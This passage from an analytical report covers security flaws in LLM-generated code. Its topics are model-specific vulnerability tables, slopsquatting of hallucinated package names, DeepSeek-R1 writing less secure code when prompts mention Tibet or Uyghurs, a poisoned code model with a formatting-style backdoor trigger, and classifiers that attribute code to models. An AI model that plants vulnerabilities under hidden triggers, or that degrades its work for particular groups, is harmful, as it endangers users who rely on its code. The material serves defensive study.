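U(r) is the number of features that already have rule *r* on their lists, and λ is 0.8. In the example, SQL injection is 2.2 times as common in the search feature as it is overall (0.575 / 0.259), while missing rate limits are only 0.75 times as common. If missing rate limits are already on the login list, the penalty divides that 0.75 by 1.8, which leaves 0.42. The method also drops any rule with fewer than three findings for a feature, so debug mode isn't on the search list. An engineer reviewing a new site by the same model notes its features and looks up their lists. On the clinic's search page, the engineer would check for SQL injection first.

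### How well the tables predict flaws

Kordonsky and colleagues built tables for six models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Composer (from the company behind the coding agent Cursor) and xAI's Grok. The models wrote 900 applications of five kinds: online shops, internal business tools, social media, blogs and dashboards. For each kind, the researchers used five tasks, each worded in five ways, to build the tables and five other tasks to test them. They compared each table's predictions with what the scanners CodeQL and Semgrep found in the test applications.

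With Semgrep, the table made at least one correct prediction in 72.5% of projects, compared with 20.3% for the same number of rules picked at random. With CodeQL, the figures were 69.4% and 10.1%. The lists were short enough to be practical, averaging about eight Semgrep rules or five CodeQL rules per project. The tables' success did not depend only on naming the most common flaws. After the researchers removed the three most frequent Semgrep rules from both the predictions and the findings, the tables were still right at least once in 63.6% of the projects that had other findings, compared with 18.3% for random picks.

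However, any experienced tester could beat random guessing without knowing which model wrote the site, because they know that search boxes are common targets for SQL injection. The relevant test of model attribution is whether the right model's table works better than the wrong one's.

Kordonsky and colleagues made this comparison by looking up each application in the table of one of the other five models, chosen at random, and repeating the exercise ten times. They measured coverage, the share of an application's scanner findings that the table had listed. With Semgrep, the wrong table lowered coverage by 16.4 percentage points on average, a factor of 1.36. Those two numbers are enough to work out the coverage in both conditions. If *c* is the coverage with the right table, then

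c / (c − 16.4) = 1.36

c = (1.36 × 16.4) / 0.36 ≈ 62

The right table therefore covered about 62% of the findings. The wrong one covered about 46%, which is 1/1.36, or about 74%, of the right table's coverage. Roughly three quarters of what the table predicts thus comes from knowledge that carries over from one model to another, such as which flaws tend to accompany a file download, and the remaining quarter comes from knowing which model wrote the code.

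The published tables contain examples of both kinds of knowledge. Four of the six tables link file downloads to path traversal, and the other two have no entry for downloads. For password logins, Claude Opus 4.5's table lists weak random numbers, Grok's lists sensitive data stored as plain text, and Gemini 3 Flash's lists debug mode and missing rate limits. Gemini 3 Pro's login entry lists cross-site scripting and unsafe redirects. It is identical to GPT-5.2's and has nothing in common with Gemini 3 Flash's. An engineer who knew only that the site came from Gemini wouldn't know which Gemini model's list to use.

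Shared training data may explain why so many flaws carry over from one model to another. *Broken by Default* (2026), a study that used formal verification, suggests this explanation for memory errors in C. Most C code on the internet doesn't check whether a size calculation has overflowed before it reserves memory, and models seem to have learned to leave out the check.

Even a quarter may overstate the value of knowing the model's name. An engineer who didn't know the model could pool the tables of all six models instead of picking one at random, and the pooled table would contain the flaws that most models share. Kordonsky and colleagues don't report how well a pooled table would do. Also, Composer's table covers 28 features and Gemini 3 Flash's only seven, so a lookup in the wrong table can fail just because the feature isn't there. On the other hand, the average hides large differences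 between models. Using the wrong table lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on the looser measure, at least one correct prediction, by 13.8 points and Grok's by 25.7.

The researchers also argue that the flaws are characteristic of the model because they recur across different kinds of application. On average, 54% of the feature-flaw pairings found in one kind of application also appeared in the other four kinds, while only 36% appeared more than once within the same kind. But the other four kinds contain about four times as many applications, which gives more chances for a match. A flaw that every model produces would also recur across kinds as much as one peculiar to Grok. Only 12% (Grok) to 36% (Composer) of the pairings appeared under more than one of the five wordings of the task, so many of a model's flaws depend on how the task is worded.

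### What the table adds to a scan

A scanner finding doesn't prove that code can be exploited. When Kordonsky and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were real insecure patterns. They also tried the method on a matchmaking site that Grok had written. Following the table's suggestions, they found that the login page allowed unlimited attempts and that the search code used patterns that took 6.7 seconds to process a 30-character input in a timing test. They couldn't confirm a third suggestion, an injection attack on the login page, because the site's database wasn't running. The table covered two of the four types of flaw that the scanners reported.

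An engineer who has the source code has less use for these predictions. Running Semgrep on the clinic's code would return the findings that the table is meant to predict, along with the lines responsible, whichever model wrote the code. The table is more useful when scanning is impossible, for example when a hospital buys a finished product and never sees its code. A table built from slower, more thorough tests could also help an engineer who has the source. For instance, manual reviews of a model's sample applications could help the engineer choose which parts of the code to read by hand. Kordonsky and colleagues mention combining their tables with dynamic tests, but leave it to future work.

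Attackers stand to gain more than the engineer does from knowing which model wrote a site, because they usually don't have the source. They can generate sample applications with the same model, scan those for flaws and try the most likely ones on the real site. Keeping the model's name secret would not protect a site much, because a table for the wrong model keeps about three quarters of its coverage.

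A model's flaws change from one release to the next, so each version needs its own table. Making one is cheap while the developer still offers that version. The tables stopped improving after about 20 sample projects, and the whole study cost $419.40.

A more serious problem is that reviewers may check code less carefully when they know it came from a relatively safe model. De Moura and colleagues cite evidence that people who used AI assistants wrote less secure code but were more confident in its security, and a "safer model" label could make reviewers overconfident too. In de Moura's tests, the worst and best of the newest flagships produced 28 and 13 working but insecure programs in every 100. If a careful review catches 80% of these, 5.6 insecure programs get past the reviewer from the worst model and 2.6 from the best. But if the reviewer only skims the safer model's code and catches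 40%, 7.8 get past, which is more than from the worst model.

An engineer could instead use the model's name to choose a different model as reviewer, on the theory that it would have different blind spots. This gains less than one might expect, because models can often recognise flaws in their own code. *Broken by Default* asked five models to review vulnerable code that they had written themselves, and they detected the flaw in 70 of 89 cases (79%). GPT-4o caught 12 of 18 and Mistral Large caught all 17. Even a review by the same model is therefore worth having, and it doesn't require a record of which model wrote the code.

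### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes generate instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the package's name and upload malware under it, and the next programmer who gets the same instructions may install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. An engineer who knew which model wrote a program, and which fake package names that model tends to generate, could check the code for those names.

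Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured the problem with 16 models and 576,000 code samples. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models, and the models invented 205,474 different names. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create "Slopsquatting" Supply Chain Threat*, when the researchers ran the same prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never did. An attacker can therefore find names worth registering by asking a model the questions that programmers ask.

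At that time, an engineer could judge this risk much better by knowing whether a commercial or an open model had written the code. Among leading models, the difference between the two kinds has since almost vanished. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the package names against the live registries. Names missing from the registries made up between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with public weights, had a rate of 4.80%.

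Even the ranking of the models depends on whether invented packages are counted per package mentioned or per answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package but the lowest per answer, partly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. The programming language made more difference than the model. Each model's share of invented packages was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points higher in Python than in JavaScript, while the best and worst models were only 1.4 points apart.

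Churilov also found that all five models invented 104 of the same non-existent package names. These are about 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. An attacker who registers one of them could reach users of every model in the study, and an engineer who finds one in a project learns almost nothing about which model put it there.

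The rest of the names do differ between models. On average, two models shared only 22% of the names that either one invented. The two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, overlapped by 18%, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from rival companies, overlapped by 34%. A list of the names one model invented would therefore be a poor guide to the names a closely related model invents.

A defender probably doesn't need such a list, because a program can look up every package in a project, whichever model suggested it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) warn in *Package Hallucinations* that an attacker may already have registered the name, so the lookup has to do more than confirm that the package exists. In Churilov's study, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. At least 23 other names the models suggested had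 belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. A careful engineer would also check how old a package is, who published it and whether anybody else uses it.

The type of model still matters outside the leading group. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some very small, and found that on average 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Nearly half of the packages named by one small Qwen model were invented. Giving the models relevant information from a package list before they answered cut the Python average to 11.5%. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a programmer's own computer already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squatters or lookalikes. An organisation that learns a small local model wrote some of its code has good reason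 to check that code's packages first, but the order makes little difference because it can check all of its packages automatically.

A related attack exploits the addresses that models invent for whole projects. If a programmer asks a coding agent to download a GitHub project by name alone, the agent may have to guess which account owns it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models guessed the wrong owner for 92% of recent popular projects. Some of the wrong addresses were available for anyone to register, and coding agents downloaded from them. With an error rate that high, it makes more sense to give every agent the full address than to find out which model it runs.

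### Code that gets worse under particular conditions

A profile like FSTab depends on a model making much the same mistakes whoever is asking. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an exception. The security company tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks, combining each with 121 versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) and sending each combination five times. Most versions described a client, such as a bank in Taiwan, in terms that were irrelevant to the task. The share of answers containing vulnerable code rose from 19% with no description to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

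In one follow-up test, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group that had a sign-up form and an admin panel but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. A similar request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws.

Each of the 121 versions of the system prompt produced only 250 answers, so a few versions would look unusual by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation when the unusual results all involve topics the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike used an LLM to judge the code, and its vulnerability judgements were 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored. The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek meant to produce insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules may have had this side effect, but says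 it lacks the information to be sure.

To use this finding, an engineer would need to know the system prompt and exactly which model wrote the code. The name "R1" is ambiguous because people use it for both DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in the smaller model.

An attacker can create a trigger on purpose by poisoning a model's training data with harmful examples. In *Poison with Style* (2026), the trigger is a style of code formatting in the prompt, so a programmer could set it off without typing any unusual word. In tests for missing input checks (CWE-20), the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code 90.9% of the time when the trigger was present and 5.8% when it wasn't. The original model's rate was 3.4%. The two models would have looked nearly equal in a security test that used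 only ordinary prompts, and in a Feature-Security Table built from those prompts.

In this case, the identity of the model matters far more than in the comparisons between ordinary models. With the trigger present, the poisoned copy was about 27 times as likely to write vulnerable code as the original model normally was. But the version name would not reveal the danger, because a poisoned copy can have the same name as the clean one. An organisation would have to know which weights file it had run. It could also test the model before using it, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a way to do so without access to the weights.

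### Recalling everything one version wrote

An organisation that discovers a fault in one version of a model might want to find the code that version generated and check it, just as a carmaker that discovers a faulty brake part looks up which cars contain it and recalls them.

Suppose a health service's software has 10,000 functions, 1,000 of them written by one model version. The service discovers that this version often leaves out the check on whether the logged-in user may see the requested record. The fault is in 50 of the version's functions (5%) and 18 of the other 9,000 (0.2%). No scanner can find it reliably, because the rules about who may see what are unwritten and known only to the staff. A person has to read each function, which takes half an hour.

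Readers would need 5,000 hours to read everything and, if they missed nothing, would find all 68 faults. If the service knows which functions the version wrote, they can read only those and find 50 faults in 500 hours. The remaining 4,500 hours would turn up only 18 more. Here, knowing the model's identity means the service can find most of the faults with far less work and fix them before anyone exploits them.

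This result depends on the version being much worse than everything else. Suppose the fault affects 3% of the other functions, because most models and many human programmers make the same mistake. The other functions then contain 270 faults, and a recall limited to that version would find only 50 of the 320 in total. It would also give the service the false impression that it had fixed the problem. For flaws that models share, such as log injection, the service should search by type of flaw, regardless of author.

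A recall is also unnecessary when a scanner can recognise the fault. If the version's mistake were a call to an unsafe library function, the service could search all 10,000 functions for that call and find every instance, including the ones that people wrote. A recall is therefore useful only for a narrow class of faults that are hard to detect automatically and much more common in one version's code than elsewhere. The flaws in a poisoned model's code could well be of this kind, particularly if nobody has yet worked out what they are.

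All this assumes that the service recorded the version when the code was written. If it didn't, it would have to infer the version from the code. A classifier that recognises 95% of the version's functions and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 950 of the version's functions and 450 others. The recall would then take 700 hours instead of 500 and find about 48 of the version's 50 faults. But if the version had written only 100 of the 10,000 functions, the classifier would flag 95 of those and 495 others. About five in six of the flagged functions would be mistakes by the classifier, and looking for the version's five faults would take nearly 300 hours of reading.

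## Working out the model from the code alone

The recall in the last example relied on a classifier that was right 95% of the time. Several research groups have reported similar accuracy, but mostly on unedited code from a few known models. Accuracy falls steeply when the code is more varied or comes from a model that wasn't in the classifier's training data.

### From code to probabilities

Researchers give several models the same programming tasks, label each program with the model that wrote it, train a classifier on most of the programs and test it on the rest.

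The simplest classifiers use features chosen by a person, such as how many comments a program has, how long its variable names are and how deeply its loops are nested. Researchers used this method, called stylometry, on human programmers long before LLMs. A learning algorithm then finds which combinations of features go with each model. One popular algorithm, XGBoost, builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier trees.

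Newer classifiers find their own features. They cut the code into tokens, which are short pieces such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a name. An encoder, a neural network that has usually been trained on a large amount of other code, turns the tokens into a list of several hundred numbers. A final layer converts this list into one score for each candidate model, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

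P(model *i*) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

Here s_i is the score of model *i* and K is the number of candidates. If five candidates score 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a probability of 56%, the second 21% and the others just under 8% each, so the classifier picks the first. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network so that the right model gets a higher probability next time.

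Bisztray and colleagues built the classifier CodeT5-Authorship from CodeT5+, a 770-million-parameter model with an encoder that processes code and a decoder that generates it. They removed the decoder because attribution doesn't require generating code. The encoder takes the first 512 tokens of a C program, and two added layers turn its output into probabilities.

### What the C experiment measured

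To get their training data, the researchers wrote 300 task templates with blanks in them. One asked for a program that sorts a list of integers using bubble sort, with the number of integers left blank. Filling in the blanks gave 4,000 tasks. Eight models attempted every task, which produced 32,000 programs after the researchers removed exact duplicates and code that wouldn't compile. They used 80% for training and 20% for testing.

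CodeT5-Authorship distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With five candidates from different companies, it reached 95.40%, compared with 20% for guessing. DeepSeek-V3 was the hardest to recognise, with 723 of its 800 test programs correctly attributed. Much of the signal is easy to find, since XGBoost reached 90.8% on the same five after less than a minute of training, while CodeT5-Authorship took about three hours to train.

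However, the test was easier than it looks. Each template produced about 13 versions, and the study describes no step that kept all versions of a template together in either the training or the test data. The researchers also deliberately kept near-copies, such as programs that differ only in their variable names, because small differences can reveal a model's style. If they split the programs at random, a GPT-4o test program that sorts 40 numbers would have had about ten close variants in the training data, such as GPT-4o programs that sort 15 or 72 numbers.

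The classifier could therefore do well by learning how GPT-4o writes a bubble sort, but that wouldn't help it recognise GPT-4o's work on a clinic's appointment form. The 95.40% applies to new versions of familiar tasks and is probably too high for the unfamiliar tasks engineers normally have. Bisztray and colleagues also tried some entirely new prompts. The classifier correctly attributed code from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with 99% and 100% confidence, but they don't say how many programs they tested, and a classifier's confidence can be far higher than its accuracy.

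### Separating the style from the task

Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping 228 of their 2,869 tasks out of the training data. Their classifier, the Disentangled Code Attribution Network (DCAN), is also designed to ignore the task, because two programs that solve the same problem have a lot in common whoever wrote them, and these similarities can obscure the smaller differences between models.

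DCAN's encoder turns a program into a list of 768 numbers. A second network estimates the part of the list that comes from the task, and DCAN subtracts this estimate:

model-specific part = whole list − task part

The classifier uses only the model-specific part that remains, and it is trained to name the right model from that part. A second training objective, with a fifth of the weight, is to make the task parts of two programs as similar as possible when different models wrote them for the same task.

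DCAN chose among four candidate models with 92.72% accuracy on code without comments and 98.38% on code with them. GPTSniffer, an older classifier adapted to the same test, reached 89.17% and 95.78%. These results suggest that high accuracy on new tasks is possible, at least for short algorithm exercises and four candidates.

The subtraction seems to contribute very little. On Java code without comments, DCAN got 93.17% from the model-specific part and 92.65% from the whole list. The task part alone gave 24.89%, about the same as guessing. The researchers take this as a sign that they had separated task from style. But the second aim only pulls task parts together and doesn't push those of different tasks apart, so a task part that was identical for every program would satisfy it perfectly and do no better than guessing.

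Accuracy varied with language and difficulty. Without comments, it was 96.28% for Go but only 85.28% for Python. When Guo and colleagues trained DCAN on the other three languages and tested it on Python, accuracy without comments fell to 69.70%. It was 93.48% with comments, presumably because a model phrases its comments similarly in any language. Code for harder tasks was often easier to attribute than code for simple ones, which tend to have a standard solution that every model produces.

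### Code with its names and layout removed

Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, extended the C experiment to 20 models and to code stripped of many visible signs of style. They had each model do 250 web-server tasks, such as building a link shortener, ten times each, which produced 50,000 programs. Automatic tools then made several altered copies of each program. Minifying removes comments, spaces and line breaks. Mangling replaces the names of variables and functions with very short ones. Obfuscation scrambles a program to make it hard to read, and deobfuscation partly reverses this.

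The table gives the accuracy of their classifier, CodeT5-JSA, on three kinds of code. The five-model test used only OpenAI models.

| Code | 5 models | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 93.6% | 86.0% |
| Mangled | 90.0% | 89.7% | 83.6% |
| Deobfuscated | 89.9% | 89.8% | 79.9% |

Results for minified and mangled code were almost the same. The study's headline figure for 20 models is 88.5%. The lower figure of 86.0% probably comes from a faster, less precise training method, which the researchers say lowers results by one to three percentage points.

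These programs raise the same doubt as the C programs, because the ten attempts at a task could be split between the training and test data. Tihanyi and colleagues checked this with 500 programs for new tasks, and accuracy with five candidates fell by only one or two points. If the C results are inflated to a similar degree, the template problem affects them only slightly.

Closely related models were harder to separate. A simpler classifier, BERT, scored 97.9% on five models from different companies and 90.2% on five from OpenAI. Most of its errors were between variants of the same release. The distinctions between versions matter most for security and are also the hardest to make.

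The researchers conclude that classifiers rely on the deeper structure of a program. They compared how data moves through programs and found a median similarity of 0.46 between two programs by GPT-4o, against 0.11 between one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-5. This shows that structural differences exist, but not that the classifier used them. It may have used other clues that mangling leaves in place, such as the choice of library and the wording of error messages. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each kind of code. A classifier trained only on ordinary code might do much worse on mangled code.

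### More models and more varied code

*AICD Bench* is a much harder test. It has two million pieces of code in nine languages, written by people and by 77 models from 11 families. In its second task, the classifier must sort code into 12 classes, one for each model family and one for human authors.

The benchmark scores classifiers by macro F1. For one class, precision is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of that class's programs that it finds. F1 combines them:

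F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare family counts as much as a common one. A perfect classifier scores 1.

The best classifier, ModernBERT, scored 0.33. One based on CodeT5+, the model behind CodeT5-Authorship, scored 0.054, the same as always giving the most common answer. The researchers trained all the neural classifiers with the same settings and didn't aim for the best possible result, so better training would probably help.

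They also compared models in the training data with new models from the same families. Macro F1, averaged over the classifiers, was 0.149 for the familiar models and 0.046 for the new ones. Both averages are low partly because several classifiers had learned almost nothing, but a fall of more than two thirds is still a bad sign. An engineer using such a classifier faces the same problem whenever a company releases a new version of its model.

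An "OpenAI" label from ModernBERT is very good evidence that an AI wrote the code, but weak evidence about which one. ModernBERT gave that label to 80.7% of the code from OpenAI (represented only by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), 21.7% of the code from Microsoft's Phi models and 0.1% of human-written code. It was therefore about 800 times as likely to give the label to OpenAI code as to human code, but only 3.7 times as likely to give it to OpenAI code as to Phi code. A "DeepSeek" label barely helps distinguish DeepSeek from Google's Gemma, because ModernBERT gave it to 7.0% of DeepSeek's code and 6.3% of Gemma's. ModernBERT also labelled more than half of the code from Gemini, Google's other family, as Gemma.

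Even telling human code from AI code is less reliable than these figures suggest. In a separate task that tested only this distinction and included unfamiliar languages and kinds of software, every classifier the researchers trained scored below random guessing.

### How 88.4% accuracy can hide a failure

Some of the same researchers organised SemEval-2026 Task 13, a public competition. In Subtask B, teams had to attribute code to a human or to one of ten model families, and the test included new models from those families. Of the 500,000 training examples, 442,000 were human-written, 10,000 came from OpenAI models, and about 2,000 came from each of the smallest families.

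Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a standard classifier on this data without correcting for the imbalance. It was 88.4% accurate, yet its macro F1 was 0.086. A classifier that answered "human" every time would produce almost the same two numbers. Take 1,000 programs, 884 of them by people:

accuracy = 884 / 1,000 = 88.4%

human precision = 884 / 1,000 = 0.884, human recall = 884 / 884 = 1

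human F1 = 2 × 0.884 × 1 / 1.884 = 0.938

The classifier never predicts any of the ten model families, so its F1 for each is 0 and its macro F1 is 0.938 / 11, or 0.085. The trained classifier had learned almost nothing about which model wrote which code.

Chauhan and Nur then weighted errors on the rare families more heavily during training. On their validation data, macro F1 rose to 0.345 while accuracy fell to 78.7%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the earlier classifier, which was useless. Accuracy would also mislead an engineer whose colleagues use one model for nearly everything, because a classifier that always names that model will look accurate but miss every function written by any other.

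Other teams did better. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, came seventh of 34 with 0.422. Their classifier used the beginning and end of each program and averaged nine predictions. It was reliable on human-written code and on one model family, apparently OpenAI's, but none of their classifiers got an F1 above 0.11 on what seems to be DeepSeek's code. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, came 13th with 0.396, compared with 0.229 for the organisers' baseline and 0.091 for random guessing. They describe the leading teams' margins as significant, so scores above 0.422 are possible.

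The number of candidates can't explain why these scores are so far below those of the earlier studies, since Tihanyi and colleagues had 20 candidates and still reached 86%. Their programs all came from one set of tasks, with equal numbers from each model. The competition mixed many kinds of code and grouped several models under each family name, so a family may not have a single style to learn.

### What gives a model away

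In the C study, adding structural measurements such as the shape of a program's syntax tree improved the simpler classifiers by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Removing comments made much more difference, lowering BERT's accuracy in choosing among five candidate models from 92.65% to 85.45% in tests by Bisztray and colleagues.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, looked at such clues by asking language models with no special training to recognise code. This would be the easiest method for an engineer, who could paste a function into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. Most of the code was solutions to 257 short Python tasks.

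When models were shown one solution and asked whether they had written it, their results were close to guessing. Barkhordar and Thapa measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model accepts its own code and rejects other models' code. It ranged from 49% to 58% across five models and three sets of tasks, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 never identified a solution as its own, but its ordinary accuracy was still above 60% because other models wrote two thirds of the solutions.

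When the models had to pick their own solution out of two, most tended to claim the longer, better documented one. Some seemed to do better in this test, but a model's accuracy closely followed how often its own solution was the longer one (a correlation of 0.93 over 14 pairings). GPT-5 was right 81.9% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, but always picking the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which writes short code, kept claiming GPT-5's work and was right only 30.5% of the time.

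Naming the two candidate models could make attribution less accurate. Given one solution by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.3-Codex correctly identified Opus's code only 7.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It usually attributed the solution with a docstring, a description at the top of a function, to Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written docstrings for 98% of these tasks, but Opus 4.6 had done so for only seven of 257. GPT-5.3-Codex may have applied a stereotype about Claude, or it may have attributed the more polished code to the model with the better reputation.

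The researchers then normalised the code by removing docstrings, comments and type annotations (notes on what kind of data a variable holds), giving local variables neutral names and standardising the layout. The programs still passed exactly the same tests as before. Ten of the 12 repeated recognition tests now gave results between 44% and 58%, none clearly different from guessing. The other two results reflected differences in length that normalisation had not removed.

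Barkhordar and Thapa trained a simple classifier that counts short sequences of characters, and tested it only on tasks it hadn't trained on. With five candidate models, normalising the code cut its accuracy from 73.4% to 40.7%, still twice what guessing would give. It distinguished GPT-5's normalised code from each other core model's 93% to 96% of the time. For other pairs the range was 58% to 83%, with the lowest figure, little better than guessing, for Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiMo-V2-Pro. On about a third of the tasks, those two models' solutions became identical after normalisation, so no method could have told them apart.

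Removing names and layout from the JavaScript programs weakened their signal much less. They were complete web services, whereas the core models' Python solutions averaged between 7 and 20 lines, and a model's habits have more chances to appear in a longer program. The JavaScript classifier also had about 2,000 training examples per model, compared with a couple of hundred here.

Some apparent habits are accidents of the experiment. The model Codestral left a stray formatting marker in 79 of its 257 answers, which made its code easy to spot but had nothing to do with how it programs. In an early version of one prompt, Barkhordar and Thapa listed the authors' names in the same order as their solutions. Most models scored between 86% and 99% until the researchers fixed the mistake.

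### Why laboratory accuracy doesn't carry over

Most of these classifiers do closed-set attribution, meaning they must choose from a fixed list. The clinic's function came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5. CodeT5-Authorship's five-way list has only one Claude model, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the families in *AICD Bench* don't include Claude. Either classifier would still attribute the function to one of its candidates. The probabilities wouldn't show that the true model was missing, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. If every score were ten points lower because a program resembled none of the candidates, the probabilities would be the same.

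If a classifier is right 95% of the time about the models on its list, but 40% of the AI-written functions in a repository come from other models, at most 57% of its answers can be right (0.6 × 0.95). Open-set attribution would allow the answer "none of these", but Bisztray's and Tihanyi's groups both leave it to future work.

New versions make any list out of date. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 use docstrings so differently that a habit learned from one Claude model can be badly misleading when applied to another. Adding a version to the list is cheap while the model is available. The whole C dataset cost about $350 to generate, and half as many programs per model would have given similar accuracy. But companies withdraw models, so an engineer investigating an old function may be unable to get samples from the model that wrote it. Barkhordar and Thapa collected their first results in March 2026,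 and by September two of the Grok models they had used were no longer on sale.

In these attribution experiments, researchers altered code only with automatic tools, for example to mangle or normalise it. The clinic's student renamed variables and deleted comments by hand, which removed many of the clues most useful to classifiers and added some new ones. *AICD Bench* includes a test on mixed code, meaning human-written programs that an LLM had rewritten or completed. ModernBERT labelled only 39.1% of this code as mixed and 58.1% as purely AI-written. Identifying the model behind such code would presumably be even harder.

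Many projects also run a formatter, which automatically gives all the code the same layout. This removes clues such as indentation and the placement of brackets. The results on minified JavaScript suggest that a classifier can still attribute code without these layout clues if it was trained on code in the same form. Formatters usually leave names and comments alone, so they hinder attribution less than the student's edits do.

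Shorter samples are also harder to classify. Chauhan and Nur found that cutting programs from 512 tokens to 64 lowered a classifier's macro F1 from 0.993 to 0.946, even though it only had to tell human code from AI code of a familiar kind. The function behind the clinic's security flaw may be just a few lines long. An engineer could combine the evidence from several functions if the same model wrote all of them. With a likelihood ratio of 3.7 for OpenAI against Phi, five "OpenAI" labels would together give a ratio of about 700, but only if the classifier's errors were independent. Functions in one project share prompts, libraries and conventions, so a classifier that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the others.

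A developer may ask one model to tidy up code that another wrote. Barkhordar and Thapa cite evidence from ordinary text that rewriting makes the original author harder to identify and adds the rewriter's style. A classifier may then correctly name the model that tidied a function, even though the flaw came from the model that first wrote it. Research on code has mostly looked at whether rewriting hides AI involvement, and the accounts differ. Bisztray and colleagues report that on CodeMirage, another benchmark, the F1 for detecting AI-written code fell from 0.95 to 0.65 after a different model paraphrased it. *AICD Bench* reports that the best classifiers on the same benchmark stayed above 0.80.

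Deliberate disguise is a more serious problem, because the person doing it can change whichever features the classifier relies on. Bisztray and colleagues cite an experiment on human programmers' code in which small changes misled two leading classifiers in 99% of attempts. *AICD Bench* includes code from models that researchers had prompted or trained to write like people. ModernBERT identified 72.2% of this code and misclassified 7.3% as human-written, but it had been trained on examples of such code, which a real investigator might not have.

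A person could also make one model's code look like another's, so that a classifier identifies the wrong model with high confidence. Tihanyi and colleagues list this as an open risk, and none of these experiments measured how often it would work. A clinic's engineer can usually ignore this risk because few developers have reason to disguise which model they used. Lecturers and lawyers deal with people who may have a strong reason to do so, which makes the same classifier result weaker evidence for them.

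## Recording the model when the code is written, and what happens when the record is missing

The classifiers described above are meant to identify which model wrote the code, a fact that was easy to look up when the code was generated. Every request from a coding agent goes to a particular model, and saving that model's name takes almost no effort. The record helps the clinic's engineer only if it includes the model's version, nobody has changed or deleted it, and it is still attached to the code months later.

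The last condition often fails. Many projects squash a pull request before merging it, combining its commits into one new commit with a new message. Programmers also copy functions from one project to another without the history, and they edit what agents write. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests by Claude Code had needed further changes.

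The table lists the main kinds of record, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Record | What it names | Who can alter it | After squashing | After copying or editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Whatever the person chooses to say | The person | Depends on where the person wrote it | Copies lose it, and edits make it out of date |
| Commit trailer | Usually the agent, sometimes the version | The developer and whoever merges the code | Survives only if the new message keeps it | Copies lose it, and edits make it inaccurate |
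| Bot account | The agent | The developer, by using another account | The new commit may show a different account | Copies lose it |
| Line-level trace file | The version, for each range of lines | Anyone who can change the repository | Survives if a tool updates it | Copies lose it, and edits shift the lines |
| Bill of materials | Models that the finished product contains | Whoever builds the product | No effect | Doesn't follow individual lines |
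| Signed record | Whatever the signer states | Nobody, without the change showing | Doesn't cover the new commit | No longer matches the code |
| Provider's log | The exact version | The provider | No effect | Harder to match with the code |

### Disclosure, trailers and bot accounts

Some projects ask contributors whether they used AI. A careful contributor can give more detail than any automatic record, for example that Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function and a person rewrote its database command. But a project that doubts the answer has little evidence to check it against. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only supplied autocompletion, and the commits carried no agent's signature. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's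 comment, but nothing in the repository could confirm either account.

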